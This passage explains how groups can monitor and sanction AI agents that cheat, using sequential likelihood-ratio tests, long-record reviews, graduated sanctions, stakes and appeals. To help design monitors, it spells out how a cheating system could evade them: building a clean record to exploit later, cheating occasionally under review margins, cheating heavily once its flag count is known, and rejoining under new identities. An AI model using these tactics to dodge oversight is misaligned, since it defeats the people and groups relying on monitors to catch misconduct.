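Counting flags ignores the checks a system has passed. The sequential test in Wald's *Sequential Tests of Statistical Hypotheses* (1945) uses both flags and passes. With this monitor, every flag multiplies the likelihood ratio by 10 (0.5/0.05) and every pass multiplies it by about 0.53 (0.5/0.95). The group sanctions the system if the ratio reaches an upper limit, clears it if the ratio falls to a lower limit, and otherwise checks again.

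If the group aims for about 1% false convictions and about 5% misses, Wald's formulas give limits of 95 and 0.05 for the likelihood ratio. Two flags in a row give a ratio of 100, so the group acts. Five passes in a row give 0.04, so it clears the system. A flag, a pass and another flag give 53, so the group keeps checking.

This test convicts about 0.5% of honest systems and 96% of cheats, both better than the rule of waiting for three flags in ten checks. It needs an average of 6.5 checks to decide about an honest system, while the three-flag rule uses almost all ten. Wald and Wolfowitz proved that no other test with error rates as low needs fewer checks on average, whether the system is honest or not. The test mostly saves checks on honest systems, since a cheat lasts about six checks under either rule.

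### Limiting false alarms over a lifetime

A cleared system could start cheating the next day, so the group has to keep testing it. If the test restarts after each clearance, an honest system goes through about 150 tests in 1,000 checks and has about a 56% chance of being convicted at least once.

One way to limit this risk is never to restart. Wald showed that if a system is honest, the probability that its likelihood ratio ever reaches 100 is at most 1%, however long the checking lasts. But a good record then protects a system that turns dishonest, including one that built the record in order to exploit it. After 20 passes the ratio is about 0.000003, and it would take eight flags in a row to raise it to 100.

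The alternative is to restart the test but require more evidence each time. Keeping the total risk below 1% over 150 tests would require an upper limit of about 15,000, which takes five flags in a row to reach instead of two. The group would catch a newly dishonest system later than with a limit of 95, but the system's past record would no longer protect it.

The decision to investigate further also has a threshold. Kaplow shows that this threshold rises with the resources needed to collect more evidence, so a group may reasonably drop a strong suspicion that is hard to investigate and pursue a weaker one that is easier to check. If other machines can easily recompute a suspect gradient, even slight suspicion justifies doing so. Investigating an accusation that can be settled only by reading millions of words of transcripts requires stronger initial evidence or higher stakes.

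### Reviewing a long record

In *Repeated Principal-Agent Games with Discounting*, Radner (1985) studied a principal who can't see how hard an agent works. Under a review strategy, the principal doesn't penalize single bad results but adds up all results over a long period. A penalty period follows if the total falls short of what honest work should produce by more than a set margin. Radner proved that sufficiently patient players can get as close as they like to efficient cooperation this way.

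Reviews work because the monitor's random errors average out over many checks. Over 100 checks with the same monitor, an honest system collects five flags on average and a constant cheat collects 50. If the group punishes systems with 13 or more flags, it punishes only 0.15% of honest systems and practically every constant cheat. When cheating gains 2 points a round, a sanction of 200 points cancels the gain from 100 rounds, and honest systems lose an average of 0.3 points per review. If the group punished every flag separately, it would need a sanction of 4.4 points per flag, and honest systems would lose an average of 22 points over the same 100 rounds.

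The margin still lets a system gain by cheating occasionally, though. A system that cheats in five of the 100 rounds gains 10 points and has a 2% chance of punishment, so it loses 4 points on average. Cheating yields a net gain up to about eight rounds. The sanction would have to be about 1,700 points to remove the gain from cheating in even one round. Honest systems would then lose 2.5 points per review on average, still much less than 22.

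But a system can lose that much from exclusion only if it values the distant future. If membership is worth 3 points a round and each round counts 1% less than the one before, a permanently excluded system loses about 300 points. This is one reason Radner's result requires patience.

A cheat that knows its own count can do even better. If it has three flags after 90 checks, it can cheat in all ten remaining rounds with only a 0.1% chance of reaching 13 flags. Ending reviews at unpredictable times would make this harder to plan.

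A simple record is enough for a review. Cho (1995), in *On the complexity of repeated principal agent games*, examined Radner's setting with players who don't discount the future and found that a running score with a single threshold achieved nearly everything that more complex strategies could. A group also doesn't gain much by hiding results until the review ends. Sugaya and Wolitzky (2025), in *Nonrecursive dynamic incentives*, found that as players become more patient, inefficiency shrinks at the same rate whether signals are private or public, under a condition on how well the signals distinguish players' conduct.

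### Rare severe sanctions or frequent mild ones

Checks cost money, so a group may want to check less often and punish more severely. Polinsky and Shavell trace this idea to Becker (1968). Suppose the accurate monitor in the first table checks one round in 20 instead of every round, and the sanction rises from 2.2 points to 44. Deterrence and an honest member's average loss of 0.11 points per round stay the same, but the group runs 95% fewer checks. *Soft-Label Governance for Distributional Safety in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) includes this option for AI agents, as random audits with multiplied penalties.

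However, the same average loss is spread much less evenly. Over 100 rounds, about 22% of honest systems would lose 44 points or more, and the rest would lose nothing. Polinsky and Shavell explain that the best fine may be well below the maximum when people dislike risk. A company with thousands of agents could absorb the penalties as routine losses, but a hospital with one place in a joint project could not.

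Kaplow gives a better reason for severity. If a group raises the sanction and also demands stronger evidence, it can keep the same deterrence while driving away fewer honest members. The table applies this to the weaker monitor. In it, a cheat gains 20 points over ten rounds, and the group imposes the sanction at the end.

| Flags required | Smallest sanction that deters constant cheating | Honest system's average loss |
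|---|---|---|
| 1 | 33.5 | 13.4 |
| 2 | 22.1 | 1.9 |
| 3 | 21.4 | 0.25 |
| 4 | 24.2 | 0.02 |
| 5 | 32.1 | 0.002 |

Requiring five flags instead of three raises the sanction by half but cuts honest members' average loss more than a hundredfold. Running fewer checks leaves that loss unchanged. In Ambrus and Greiner's experiment, players were also better off with strong punishment than with regular punishment when records were noisy, although each player chose how much evidence to require before punishing.

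The case for a five-flag threshold is weaker when systems cheat only some of the time. A system that cheats in four of the ten rounds gains 8 points. Under the three-flag rule, this raises its expected penalty by about 8.8 points, which is more than it gains. Under the five-flag rule, the expected penalty rises by only 0.8 points, so the system still benefits from cheating. A group that raises its threshold therefore has to consider how much low-level cheating it can tolerate.

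Severe sanctions also weaken what Polinsky and Shavell call marginal deterrence. If a small exaggeration and a large fraud both bring permanent exclusion, an agent that has decided to break the rules has no reason to choose the exaggeration.

On an open network, sanctions can be only so severe, because an excluded cheat can return under a new identity and loses only what it spends to rejoin. *Soft-Label Governance for Distributional Safety in Multi-Agent Systems* proposes that agents deposit a stake and forfeit part of it after a violation. A new identity doesn't recover the forfeited stake, but the group can't take more than the agent deposited. The three-flag rule would need a stake of about 21 points, which many newcomers might be able to deposit. A stake of 1,700 points, enough to support the 100-round review, would shut most of them out. Open networks may therefore have to use milder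 sanctions on weaker evidence and accept more harm to honest members.

### Graduated sanctions

A group can set several thresholds instead of one, responding to weak evidence with a mild sanction and increasing the severity as evidence accumulates. The political scientist Elinor Ostrom, who studied how communities manage shared resources such as fisheries, included graduated sanctions among the design principles for lasting institutions.

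The likelihood-ratio rule supports this. The table assumes the weaker monitor, a 1% base rate and a system that has passed no checks between flags.

| Flags | Probability that the system is cheating | Most a false alarm may cost, relative to a miss |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9% | 0.1 times as much |
| 2 | 50% | About the same |
| 3 | 91% | 10 times as much |
| 4 | 99% | 100 times as much |

One flag might justify an extra check, two flags less weight in joint decisions, three a short suspension, and four a long exclusion. The mild early steps matter because most honest systems that receive a flag never receive three.

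*Institutional AI* (2026) applies a similar scheme to a simulated market where language-model agents run competing firms. A firm that colludes gets a public warning, then fines that rise with repeated violations, then a suspension of, for example, five rounds. When the market recovers, the firm can earn credits that reduce its fines. The credits could help a wrongly punished firm recover, provided its own honest conduct is enough to earn them.

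Many language-model agents don't remember earlier interactions, so a warning may have no effect on them. *Deliberative Curation* therefore enforces sanctions through access controls, such as rate limits and suspended privileges, and notifies the agent's operator as sanctions escalate. It also gives serious violations more weight and counts them over a window long enough that scattered errors rarely trigger a higher sanction. Its simulation didn't test these sanctions, so their effectiveness is still unknown.

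If warnings expire, a cheat can offend, wait for the warning to lapse and offend again. If they never expire, honest systems eventually face harsher sanctions too, since an α of 5% produces about five false flags in every 100 checks. Basing sanctions on the rate of flags instead of the total helps with both problems, though it leaves careful cheats the same margin as Radner's reviews do.

A cheat that takes a new identity starts again on the lowest step. *Deliberative Curation* addresses this by giving newcomers the minimum voting weight, no right to review others and closer scrutiny until they build a record. Suppose this halves a newcomer's benefit of 3 points per round for 20 rounds. A returning cheat then loses 30 points, more than the three-flag rule needs for deterrence, but every honest newcomer also loses 30 points once.

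The best experimental comparison of gradual and immediate penalties concerns agents that file false reports. Ye and Steinhardt tested five mechanisms in 12 combinations of environment and bad agent. Backfire removes a reporter after one rejected report. EscRepVote, an extension of RepVote, only lowers the reporter's reliability, but it gives each invalid report more weight than the one before. The formula is

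(2 + v)/(3 + v + k(1 + 2 + … + f))

where v and f are again the numbers of valid and invalid reports and k sets the severity. With k = 3, a newcomer's reliability falls from 2/3 to 1/3 after one invalid report and to 1/6 after two.

The researchers scored each mechanism by how well it removed rule-breakers without removing rule-abiding agents, where random removal would score 1. EscRepVote came first or second in 11 of the 12 combinations. Backfire did best in several cases where the researchers had prompted bad agents to abuse the reporting system, but in another case it scored 0.72, worse than chance. In one social media test, EscRepVote and Backfire removed about the same share of rule-breakers by the end, but Backfire removed roughly twice as many rule-abiding agents.

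In a longer run, even a good monitor would eventually lose its influence under EscRepVote, because penalties grow with the square of the number of errors. With k = 3, an honest monitor whose reports are right 90% of the time has a reliability of 0.36 after 100 reports and 0.06 after 1,000. The simulations lasted only 15 rounds, too short to test this. Letting old errors expire would help good monitors keep their influence.

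The way records expire can also push an honest agent below the threshold. *Soft-Label Governance for Distributional Safety in Multi-Agent Systems* multiplies every reputation by a fixed factor at regular intervals, so that agents can't rely indefinitely on past good conduct. With a factor of 0.95, an idle agent's reputation would fall from 0.9 to below 0.6 in eight intervals. If the group excluded agents below 0.6, an honest agent that sat idle would be excluded without ever being flagged. *Deliberative Curation* avoids this problem by shrinking the counts of good and bad outcomes by the same factor, which leaves the reputation unchanged but lets new evidence change it faster.

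### Appeals

An appeal is a second test that only flagged systems take. Suppose it clears 90% of the honest systems that take it and 10% of the cheats. With the accurate monitor, the rate of false alarms that survive appeal is 0.5%, down from 5% without appeals, while the detection rate falls only from 95% to 85.5%. The likelihood ratio rises from 19 to 171. If the sanction is the smallest that deters cheating, an honest member's average loss falls from 0.11 points per round to about 0.01.

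These gains depend on the appeal panel having new evidence, or at least judging the existing evidence independently. If the panel repeats half of the monitor's false alarms because it misreads the same evidence, the false-alarm rate falls only to 2.75%. *Deliberative Curation* sends disputes over published material to a new panel that excludes the original reviewers, but only agents with high reputations may file a dispute. If a group applied this restriction to appeals against sanctions, a false alarm could lower an honest agent's reputation too far for it to appeal.

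A better way to discourage hopeless appeals is to require a deposit that the agent loses only if its appeal fails. If a cheat has a 10% chance of avoiding a sanction of size s, it will appeal only if the deposit is below s/9. An honest agent with a 90% chance will appeal as long as the deposit is below 9s. Any deposit between s/9 and 9s therefore deters the cheat but not the honest agent, provided that each knows whether it broke the rules. An unusual honest system may have a lower chance of convincing the panel, so the deposit should be near the bottom of this range.

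Cheats might also appeal just to delay a sanction. The group can prevent this by keeping urgent restrictions in force during the appeal, and it can compensate agents that win. Where new identities are easy to create, a cheat has little reason to appeal, so the decision to appeal is some evidence of honesty.

Appeals correct mistakes one at a time, but a faulty monitor can make hundreds at once. In the network of 1,000 systems, the accurate monitor should flag about 59 per round, and the number rarely exceeds 80 by chance. If it suddenly flags 150, the monitor may have broken, or many systems may have started cheating together. A group can set a limit on flags per round in advance. If the limit is exceeded, the group stops excluding systems automatically and uses only reversible restrictions until someone has checked the monitor.

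### How to choose a rule

The calculations suggest an order of work:

1. Run the monitors on systems known to be honest, including unusual ones, and measure α separately for each type. Record how often several monitors make the same mistake.
2. Measure p on planted violations, including small and well-disguised ones that a careful cheat would choose.
3. Estimate what a cheat gains (g) and what honest membership is worth (b). If p/α is below 1 + g/b for a type of member the group wants to keep, get better evidence before adding any sanction, because no level of severity will work.
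4. Estimate the base rate, the harm one round of cheating does and the cost of losing an honest member. Use them to set a separate threshold for each sanction.
5. Decide how large a risk of wrongful exclusion an honest system may face over its whole membership, and raise the threshold for exclusion until the expected number of checks meets that limit.
6. Choose the smallest sanction that still deters cheating, and compare it with what a cheat would actually lose by returning under a new name.
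7. Set the length of exclusions and the terms of appeal. Then run the system without enforcing its verdicts, and review a sample of both flagged and unflagged members.

After enforcement begins, the group should also ask members why they leave or stop offering unusual work, since false-alarm counts don't include these losses. It should repeat the measurements whenever the models change, because a new model can alter α, p and the base rate at once.

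A low threshold makes sense when a miss could do irreversible or unlimited harm, as when a robust aggregator faces more Byzantine contributors than it was set to withstand. It also makes sense when the group can quickly undo the sanction or other members can easily replace the lost work. The threshold should be high when honest members differ widely and exclusion is hard to reverse. One group may need both thresholds. For example, a payment network could hold a suspicious transfer after one flag but require four flags before it closes the account.
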